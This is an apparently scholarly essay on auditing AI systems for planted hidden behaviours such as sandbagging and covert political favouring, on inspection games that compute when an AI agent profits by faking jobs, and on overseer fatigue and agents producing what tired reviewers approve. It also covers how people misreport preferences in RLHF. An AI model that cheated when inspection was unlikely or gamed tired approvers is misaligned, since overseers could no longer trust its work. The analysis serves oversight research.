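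Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people can't search again for something they have already been told about. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI agents as auditors. They built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and let the agent make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58% with the most useful tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target model to continue. When the agent had to write those texts itself, the technique gave no improvement, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never tried it. Another tool provided summaries of earlier tests. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often and did slightly worse overall.

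We can't tell from these results how well people would do with the same tools. But the human blue team also neglected its best evidence, so a tool that works in a demonstration may not help an auditor.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim, and auditors find such aims 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they search a model and find nothing, the chance that it has a hidden aim falls from 10% to 2.7%. If they find only 22% of hidden aims, which is the AI agent's average on the hardest group of AuditBench models, the chance falls only to 8%. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors would probably have found any flaw that was there, and nobody knows how often they find flaws that arise naturally.

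Three successes out of four is weak evidence. Even if we treat the teams as a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams searched the same model. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models (including five from a practice game) can't support any statistical guarantee. In the much larger AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

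Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training leaves traces in a model that make it easier to audit. But Taylor and colleagues' red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, so auditors couldn't find evidence of it in the models' reasoning, as they might have if the sandbagging had resulted from that reasoning.

### Deciding whether to look

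Investigators in an auditing game have a fixed amount of time and good reason to expect to find something. In routine work, an auditor may have thousands of jobs to choose from, most of them fine.

Suppose an AI agent can do a job properly or fake it. If it fakes the job, it gains 4 when nobody inspects and loses 12 when the auditor does. Inspecting lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 but prevents a loss of 10 from a faked job. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

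| | Auditor inspects | Auditor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheats | −12, −1 | 4, −10 |
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agent would always comply if the auditor always inspected, making her inspections a waste of money, but would always cheat if she never inspected. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so neither has a dominant strategy, and the game can't be obviously strategy-proof.

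The only equilibrium is for both to act at random. Let y be the share of jobs the auditor inspects. Cheating then earns the agent

4(1 − y) − 12y = 4 − 16y

on average, which is zero when y is 25%. Now let x be the share of jobs on which the agent cheats. An inspection costs 1 and saves 10x on average, so the auditor breaks even when x is 10%. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general formulas: the cheating rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the benefit of a catch (1/10), and the inspection rate is the gain from cheating divided by the penalty (4/16). The penalty here is 16 because an agent that is caught goes from 4 to −12.

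The formula for cheating doesn't include the penalty. Suppose the agent loses 36 instead of 12 when the auditor catches it. The inspection rate falls to 10%, but the agent still cheats on 10% of jobs. If it cheated any less, inspections would no longer be worth their cost, the auditor would stop, and the agent would gain by cheating more. With the original penalty of 12, halving the cost of an inspection lowers cheating to 5% and leaves the inspection rate at 25%.

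Ishikawa and Fontanari show that this result depends on both sides settling into equilibrium. In their simulations, people copy others who are doing better. In small populations, chance eventually leads everybody to the same behaviour, and large penalties make crime more likely to die out.

### Inspectors in the laboratory

Real people don't settle into this equilibrium either. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play for money over 30 rounds, half as inspectors and half as potential thieves. A theft earned 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The fine was 6 points for half the rounds and 25 for the other half. The two experiments differed in which fine came first, and the observed figures cover the middle half of the rounds in each experiment.

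| Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors responded to the fine much less than the theory predicts, inspecting too little when it was small and too much when it was large. People also stole in a third to a half of cases when the fine was large and the chance of inspection was 40%, even though a theft then loses 5 points on average. The simulation that best fitted the data weighted random noise and calculation about equally. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) seems to describe the same 196 people and adds that they learned only slowly.

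The larger fine reduced theft, and Rauhut and Junker argue that it did so only because people reason imperfectly. An AI system that calculated well might respond to penalties even more strongly if the human inspector didn't adjust. For example, if the inspector checks 40% of the time regardless of the fine, stealing is always the better choice when the fine is 6 and never the better choice when it is 25.

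Making inspection more rewarding looks like a safer approach, because it reduces cheating in both theory and experiment. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted. Inspections also increased, which the theory doesn't predict but which would be little problem for an overseer.

These experiments measured how often people inspected, not whether their next inspection was predictable. The computer also regrouped the players every round, so a thief had little chance to learn one inspector's habits. An AI agent that works with the same auditor for months would have many chances to learn hers. If she inspects every fourth job, her rate is exactly 25%, but the agent can safely cheat on the other three.

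### Committing to a random draw

An auditor can avoid this problem by letting a computer choose at random which jobs to inspect. Suppose she announces that each job has a 26% chance of inspection. The agent would then lose 0.16 on average by cheating, so it complies. She loses 0.26 per job on inspections, compared with an average of 1 per job in the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, a larger penalty also helps her. If the agent loses 36 when caught, inspecting only 11% of jobs deters it.

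*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of commitment, using the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records improperly. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each record and how severe the punishment will be, and the employee then makes the best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The hospital does better than in any Nash equilibrium, and it can publish its policy because the policy doesn't depend on secrecy. The harshest punishment isn't necessarily best, because in the model harsher punishment also harms the hospital by creating a fearful workplace. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a policy as close to the best as desired.

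Blocki and colleagues point out that commitment makes the violator's choice simple. It also makes the auditor's job simpler, because she no longer has to guess what the violator expects or try to be unpredictable. Someone still has to set the inspection rate, and a rate that is too low is much worse than one that is too high. At 24%, the agent in the example always cheats and the auditor loses 7.84 per job, while at 35% she loses only 0.35. If she is unsure how much the agent gains by cheating, she should inspect more often than her best estimate suggests.

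Once the inspector has announced her policy, she has an incentive to break it. If the policy works, the agent complies, and every inspection costs her 1 and finds nothing. Whenever the random draw calls for an inspection, she would save money by skipping it, as long as the agent didn't find out. If she skips inspections often and the agent notices, it will start cheating again. An organisation therefore needs some way to hold her to the draw, such as a log that a second person checks.

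A limited inspection budget causes a similar problem. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count them as she uses them. If she can commit to her strategy, the other side obeys the rules until she has used her last inspection, after which nothing deters it. With several agents, there may be more than one equilibrium. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) designs the audit policy to guarantee the auditor a minimum result even in the worst equilibrium, where the agents may be lying.

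### When the AI system decides whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI system and a human who want much the same thing but have to coordinate, whereas inspection games assume that the two sides want opposite things. At each step, the AI system either acts on its own ("play") or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees. She can change or stop the action only if the AI system asks and she oversees, so she can't intervene when it plays, even if she has chosen to oversee.

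In the simplest version, the AI system and the human receive the same reward. They lose a lot for an unsafe action and a little each time the AI system asks or the human oversees. In one experiment these penalties were 50 and 0.1, so a dangerous step would give both players the following payoffs, ignoring a small penalty applied at every step.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI system plays | −50 | −50.1 |
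| AI system asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both sides prefer the bottom-right outcome, where the AI system asks and the human oversees. But if the AI system never asks, overseeing gains the human nothing and lowers her payoff by 0.1. If she always trusts it, asking likewise gains the AI system nothing and lowers its payoff by 0.1. Playing (acting without asking) and trusting is therefore also an equilibrium, however large the penalty for unsafe actions, and neither side has a dominant strategy.

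Changing the order of moves would fix this for the human. If she chose after seeing whether the AI system had asked, her obviously dominant strategy would be to oversee when it asked about a dangerous step and trust it otherwise. She would still have to know which steps are dangerous. Overman and Bayati have both sides choose at the same time because people can't be available to monitor every decision.

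Their main theorem states that if the AI system gains by acting alone where it would otherwise have asked, the human doesn't lose. It assumes that a single shared function tracks every gain either side can make by changing its own behaviour, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. When both have the same reward, the theorem is trivial, since anything that helps one helps the other. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most

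4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on a reward one step later, relative to one now. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this limit is 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the two sides' interests are almost identical.

No people took part in the tests. In the more realistic one, two language models with 30 billion parameters learned to play the two roles in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the AI system asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. So language models can learn the good equilibrium, but few human overseers are likely to be that consistent.

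### Overseers who get tired

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop reading them closely. People who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

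Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and the evidence about AI agents is still early and includes a lot of self-report. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and people have to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

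An auditor who follows the random draw can still miss cheating if she is too tired to read carefully. The inspection game above assumes that she always catches cheating when she inspects a job. If she catches it only with probability d and inspects a fraction y of jobs, cheating earns the agent 4 − 16dy, so she has to inspect more than 25%/d of jobs to deter it. That is 28% of jobs if d is 90%, and half of them if d is 50%. If d is below 25%, cheating pays even if she inspects every job. Fatigue lowers d, so a tired auditor has to inspect more jobs, which will tire her further.

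Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn a form of judge hacking outside debate, in which they produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The remedies they list include enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and splitting long jobs across shifts. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and giving her a break or more training if she doesn't. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

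Planted errors could also keep an auditor motivated when real problems are rare. In the example, an inspection is worth its cost only if at least one job in ten contains a problem worth 10 to catch. If the organisers plant errors in slightly more than one job in ten and pay her a bonus worth 10 for each one she finds, she has a reason to inspect even if the agent never cheats. They can pay her for accuracy on planted errors because they know where those errors are. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot them and miss the real ones.

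## Asking people to report preferences and beliefs

Organisers can check an auditor's findings against the errors they planted, but they have no answer key for what people want. Developers who build an AI system's reward from people's reports have to take most of those reports on trust, and even a sincere report can mislead them.

### From answers to a reward

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies and pick the better one, or give each reply a score. Developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts the raters' answers by scoring replies, and then train the AI system to produce replies that score highly.

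Most reward models for comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains, if reply A has reward r_A and reply B has reward r_B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal rewards for A and B predict that raters will split evenly between them. If raters pick A three quarters of the time, the best fit puts A's reward about 1.1 above B's. This gap is the same whether three quarters of the raters are certain that A is better or every rater would pick A three times out of four.

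A rater who cares how the AI system turns out may be able to move the reward towards what she wants by answering falsely. Designers can choose rules that remove this incentive, but the rater also has to realise that answering honestly serves her best.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and their ideal scores are 2, 5 and 9. If they report honestly and the developer averages the scores, the result is 5.33. The third person can raise it to 5.67 by reporting 10.

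If the developer takes the median, the middle score, the result is 5 and the third person can't raise it. Reporting 5 or more leaves the median unchanged, and reporting less moves it away from her ideal. For the same reason, the first person can't lower it, and the second already has the result they want. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for all three.

When the median report sets the result, honest reporting is guaranteed to be each person's best choice only if preferences are single-peaked. This means each person has one ideal score and, of any two scores on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. Suppose three raters report how fully a chatbot should answer medical questions, from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full answers). One rater's ideal is 10, but she would rather have a refusal than a misleading half-answer (5), and she likes a result less the nearer it is to 5. The other two report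 2 and 5. If she honestly reports 10, the median is 5, the result she likes least. If she reports 0, the median is 2, which she prefers.

Even with single-peaked preferences, honesty is not obviously dominant, because its worst possible result is worse than the best possible result of lying. If the person whose ideal is 9 reports 9 and the other two report 0, the result is 0. If she reports 10 and the other two report 5 and 9, she gets her ideal.

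Asking people one at a time doesn't help. If there are three people and each one's ideal is either 0 or 10, the median is a majority vote. The first voter may vote honestly and lose, or vote dishonestly and still get what she wants, because the other two can outvote her in either case.

Zhang's theory of neighbouring options is more encouraging. Suppose the same person is thinking of reporting 7. Raising her report to 8 changes the result only if one of the others has reported 7 or less and the other 8 or more. In that case it rises from 7 to 8, which is closer to her ideal. She can repeat this step until she reaches 9, without considering every pair of reports the others might make.

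A drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If two people mildly prefer a score of 2 and a third has urgent reasons for wanting 9, the result is 2. Using the median keeps the third person from gaining by exaggerating, but it also leaves her no way to express a strong preference honestly.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Chatbot replies differ in many ways at once, and raters usually compare replies instead of describing an ideal one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this setting. Each rater values a reply as a weighted sum of its features, with her own weights, and wants the trained system to suit her. The developer wants to maximise the raters' average benefit.

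One of their examples has two raters and two possible replies. The replies have two features, labeled detail and warmth here to make the example easier to follow. Reply A has half a unit of each, and reply B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true benefit | 0.50 | 0.75 |
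| Second rater's true benefit | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer trains the system to give reply A. But if the first rater answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, reply A appears worthless to her and reply B wins. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. Her comparisons look like those of someone who actually finds warmth annoying.

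Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one published training method, a single rater who strategically misreports her preferences can in the worst case reduce the average benefit almost to zero, even though a nearly ideal system was available. Standard RLHF has a related weakness. The same paper cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help her favourite by ranking its main rival last.

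With k raters in this model, any strategy-proof method, meaning one that makes honesty a dominant strategy, can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof relies on a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, under which a strategy-proof rule either always follows the same voter or always chooses between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and those two options may be nearly worthless to everyone. The limit applies even when the developer knows exactly what each rater has reported, so more data doesn't help. But it describes the worst possible set of preferences, and real raters probably agree with one another much more.

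Taking the median can avoid the limit if developers can adjust each feature without affecting the others. A rater then never has to give up warmth to get detail, so her best outcome is to get what she wants on every feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's weights from her comparisons and take the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in these estimates, they choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result. With enough data, this amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature.

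Raters can still gain a little by lying, because estimation errors can shift the median. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to

κ √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours poorly. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

The upper limit on the benefit the method loses has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters grows, because their median weights get closer to their average weights. The other grows with the number of raters, because it is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

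The assumption that features can be adjusted separately is strong. It fails in the example with replies A and B, where more detail comes with less warmth, and it would often fail for real chatbots, which can't be both brief and complete. The theory also assumes that raters lie by answering every comparison as if they had different tastes, but a real activist would more likely answer honestly about recipes and lie about politics.

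Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest reporting, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed giving more weight to raters who prove accurate over time, which works only for questions that have a correct answer.

Some people do try to steer AI systems. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They may not have thought of this as lying, since a person asked by a developer which reply is better could reasonably take the question to mean which reply the AI should learn from.

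### Reporting a probability

Developers also ask people for probabilities, such as how likely a claim is to be true. If developers later learn whether the claim is true, they can check these reports and pay people using a scoring rule, which turns a report and an outcome into a score.

The quadratic scoring rule penalises the square of the error. If a person reports a probability q, her loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected loss is

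p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.21 when she reports 0.7 and 0.22 when she reports 0.8.

Someone who dislikes risk might still misreport her belief to avoid a large loss. Economists therefore often use a binarised version, in which the score is her chance of winning a fixed prize. Honesty is then best for anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning, however she feels about risk. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this version by offering an $8 prize and asking people to guess which of two urns, red or blue, had been picked at random. The last column of the table shows the overall chance of winning for someone who believes red has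 a 70% chance.

| Reported chance of red | Wins if red | Wins if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |

It is harder to see that honesty is the best choice here than in a second-price auction. An honest bid does at least as well as any other bid in every case, but an honest probability is best only on average. If her honest report is 70%, then 80% would have been better if the urn is red, and 60% if it is blue. Honesty therefore isn't even dominant outcome by outcome, and it falls far short of obvious dominance, because the honest report could leave her with as little as a 51% chance of winning, while a false report of 80% could give her as much as 96%.

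Mistakes also cost very little. Reporting 80% instead of 70% lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

### When people learn how the incentives work

To make the task as easy as they could, Danz and colleagues told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that the urn was red and asked them to report it. Repeating the number gave students the best chance of winning. They all heard that an accurate report would do this, but some groups learned more than others about how the payment worked.

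About 60 people took part in each version, and each person faced ten pairs of urns. The table shows how often they reported a number different from the one on the screen.

| What participants saw | All cases | Cases where the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Their chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

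People who could see how the incentives worked misreported nearly twice as often as people who couldn't. When they misreported, they were off by 17 percentage points on average, usually toward 50%. One participant noticed that a 50% report gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is, and called this "my best chance of making the most money". This was a mistake, because if red has an 80% chance, reporting 80% wins the prize 84% of the time.

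In another version, people started without the figures but learned after each round how likely their report had made them to win. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the correct answer wasn't 50%, about 38% of the false reports had nothing to do with the incentives, since people made that many without seeing any figures. They attribute about 25% to people failing to combine the two chances, which the calculator fixed, and the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. Some people may have wanted a decent chance of winning either way, even if that lowered their overall chance. A better explanation wouldn't change these people's answers, because they understand the rule but don't want what its designers assumed they wanted.

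They propose that designers test whether a mechanism is behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that its incentives lead real people to report truthfully. They suggest two minimum requirements. Telling people about the incentives should make them more honest, and most people who see only the payoffs, without the surrounding task, should pick the option that is best in theory. The binarised rule failed both tests.

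These errors can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants didn't see the figures, men were more confident than women, which helped explain why they entered more often, as in the original study. When participants saw the figures, their reports moved towards the centre and the confidence gap disappeared.

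Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different procedure for eliciting beliefs, because people misunderstood the incentives. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

Hiding the details of the payment rule and telling people that honesty pays worked in the laboratory, where only one of the 60 people who were given no figures asked to see the rule. But raters who work for months and see what they earn will gradually learn it, as people did in the version with feedback. Asking for trust also does nothing to restrain a rater who has her own reasons to mislead the organisers.

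Repeating a number also takes no effort, whereas raters often have to work out what they believe, and payment may get them to try harder. Danz and colleagues partly checked this by having people update their estimates after seeing a ball from the urn. With the figures on screen, 33% of those estimates were far from correct, compared with 25–28% in most other versions. The figures did less harm here than in the simple task.

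### Mistaking an error for a preference

When people misunderstand a procedure, the organisers may record a preference that nobody has. In the experiment with the $2 card, most people named a selling price other than $2 on their first attempt. An analyst who didn't know what the card was worth might have concluded that some people valued it at $3. But a seller who thinks she will receive exactly the price she names has a good reason to ask for more than $2. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) argues that researchers shouldn't treat choices as revealing preferences without first checking that people understood the game.

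They used this to question some famous results in behavioural economics, which other economists had explained by saying framing changes what people want. One is the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In reply, *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reported an experiment that separated people who understood the pricing procedure from those who didn't. Even those who understood it showed a strong endowment effect.

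Both results matter for reward reporting because some odd answers are mistakes about the procedure, which clearer rules could correct, while others remain even when people understand it perfectly. To tell the two apart, the organisers need questions whose right answers they already know, like the price of the $2 card.

### Honest answers that may not be preferences

Most raters probably don't want to manipulate anything, and nobody scores their opinions against the truth. Their answers can still make a reward model inaccurate if the model is based on overly strong assumptions about raters.

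A rater may have no preference to report. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar answers end up in the data for AI systems, particularly when raters judge unfamiliar or value-laden questions. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and a different wording or order would have produced a different one.

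A reward model can't separate these cases. Suppose a rater has no view and always picks whichever reply she sees first. If the software shows reply A first three quarters of the time, the formula gives A a reward 1.1 higher than B's, just as it would for a real but moderate preference. Showing each reply first equally often would fix this error, but not a habit of picking longer replies, because a reply's length is the same in either position.

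When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer's decision about whom to exclude can therefore affect the reward a great deal. These changes don't prove that the inconsistent answers were meaningless, because removing any group of raters would flip some close votes. Excluding inconsistent raters may also remove people who care about a hard question and are torn.

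Raters can answer consistently and still interpret a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer every time the developer repeats a question, and their disagreement would appear to be about values even though it is partly about what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and rewording questions to detect unstable answers, but detecting different interpretations requires other methods, such as asking raters what they understood the question to mean.

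### Teaching people to answer the expected question

When people's answers don't match a preference model, engineers usually change the model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer. They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these values, then compared short stretches of driving. The learning algorithm had to infer the values from these comparisons alone.

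To do that, the algorithm has to assume something about how people compare paths. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin, for a total of −2, while another makes three moves towards the destination, for −3. The first path has the better score so far, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, so it ends up five points worse. If a person prefers the second path because it shows better driving, but the algorithm assumes she is comparing the scores so far, it may infer that she dislikes coins.

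Economists and computer scientists use "regret" to mean how far decisions fall short of the best ones available. Judging a decision by regret can give a different answer from judging it by its result. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The researchers tried three ways to make people's judgements match the algorithm's assumption. They displayed the relevant totals on screen, trained people to calculate them, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to get judgements based on points collected, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to get judgements based on regret.

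| Change | People per group | Intended basis for judging | Answers fitted it better? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on screen | 39–43 | Points collected | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Points collected | Yes | No, worse |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Points collected | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | No | Yes |
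| New question | 9 | Points collected | Slightly | Yes |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the totals on screen is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display them would already know the reward. Training had a clear effect within the same game, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game seems to have exhausted people. People already judged largely by regret without training, which also left less room for improvement.

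Rewording the question is the easiest change, but its effects were small. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. Neither new question significantly produced the kind of judgement they intended, and a question meant to make people consider how well a path was likely to turn out moved their answers significantly towards regret. The results for training and wording are suggestive at best, because each group had nine or ten people and reward quality was judged by eye from graphs.

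### Does this distort what the developer wants to measure?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments were designed in a way that made this nearly true, because everyone was assigned the same point values and so had no preferences of their own to lose in training. The assigned values also let the researchers compare the learned reward with the real one.

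Nobody can make that comparison for human values. Suppose raters naturally judge a chatbot's replies partly by kindness, and a developer trains them to judge only by accuracy. Their answers become more consistent and the reward model predicts them better, but the reward no longer includes kindness. The developer would see the same improvement if the training had only cleared up a confusion. Even in the driving game, people who learned to judge by points collected gave answers that fitted the assumption better but led to a worse reward. A close fit between answers and model is therefore weak evidence that the developer has measured the right thing.

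Giving raters no guidance isn't neutral, though. A vague question makes each rater choose her own interpretation, and the developer then averages answers to different questions. Developers also influence raters already. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) reviewed OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and point out that in current practice raters receive instructions about what counts as good behaviour before they start, and that developers filter out or merge disagreements. They compare RLHF with survey research, because it selects people, questions them and combines their answers, and with content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. By the standards of survey research, they find current practice weak on whether the questions measure what they claim to, whom the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

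An instruction can tell a rater what the question means or which answer to prefer. Telling her to judge the driver's decision rather than its result clarifies the question, and seems fairly safe as long as the learning algorithm also assumes she is judging the decision. Telling her that a polite refusal is always better than a blunt answer gives her a preference to report. This may be a sensible policy, but it is the developer's, and the resulting data are no evidence that raters agree with it. Many real instructions, such as a definition of "harmless", do some of both.

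Developers could test how much their wording matters by asking similar groups different versions of a question and fitting a reward to each group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for a different reason, because judgements of results and decisions contain different information. If the rewards favour the same behaviour, the choice of question probably matters little. If they don't, the developer has to decide which question to use, and collecting more answers won't settle that choice.

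Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) reports that developers may spend millions of dollars on preference data, but that as of 2026 no open model had been released with all of its human preference data. D'Alonzo and colleagues also find that developers disclose too little for anyone to judge whose values a system reflects. Without the raters' instructions and original answers, outsiders can't tell how much of a reward came from the raters and how much from what the company told them to prefer.

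## Rules, explanations and training that reduce mistakes

A company's instructions can tell raters what to prefer, but people who get too little explanation make mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, designers can change the rules, describe them differently, prepare people beforehand or help them while they work. Most of the evidence comes from auctions and matching procedures, where economists know the right choice, and it only partly applies to overseeing AI systems.

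### One small choice at a time

Someone who must choose once, before anyone else acts, needs an answer that works in every case. If the rules split her choice into steps, she has fewer cases to consider after each one. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* gives the example of a $19.8 billion radio spectrum auction in 2017, in which the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. The Commission made each station an offer, which the station could refuse and stay on the air, or accept provisionally. If the station accepted, the Commission either bought at that price or made a lower offer.

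Algorithms set the offers while tracking up to 2.7 million pairs of stations that would interfere with each other on the same channel. Most stations couldn't have checked those calculations, but they didn't need to. A station that valued its rights at $10 million only had to stay in while the offer was above that and leave once it fell below.

Laboratory results are less consistent. Splitting a decision into steps helped a great deal when people took prizes one at a time, but not when pairs divided 20 units, because they had to get several steps right in a row. Splitting seems to work best with few steps, each of them safe. Where designers can't change the order of moves, Zhang recommends keeping the rules and prompting people to compare neighbouring options. Zhang likens this to a hint for a hard mathematics problem with a short solution. The prompt is easy to add because it doesn't change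 the incentives.

Debate protocols that narrow a dispute reduce what the judge has to keep in mind, because she rules on one small claim instead of a whole case. But narrowing can't help if she doesn't know whether the small claim is true.

### Describing the choice as a menu

Designers can also leave the rules alone and change the explanation. The usual explanation of a second-price auction is that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A designer could instead say, "The other bids set a price. If your bid is above it, you buy at that price, and otherwise you pay nothing." The bidder can then see that her bid doesn't affect the price, and that bidding her true value gets her the object exactly when she wants it at that price.

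What economists call a menu description tells a participant that the other participants' reports determine a set of options, and that she will get the option from that set that her own report ranks highest. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) notes that every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, though some are too convoluted to help much.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested such descriptions on 542 people, about half of them Cornell students and the rest recruited online. Each person ranked four money prizes, and a computer assigned the prizes by deferred acceptance among that person and three simulated participants. Before playing ten rounds, people received one of five explanations. Afterwards they answered 18 questions that tested whether they understood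 that ranking the prizes by value was always the best strategy. One question, for example, was whether a different ranking could have won them a better prize.

| What people learned | Score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| How the procedure works, step by step | 56% | 56% |
| How it works, described as a menu | 58% | 50% |
| Only that there is a menu | 71% | 59% |
| Only a textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
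| Neither | 54% | 48% |

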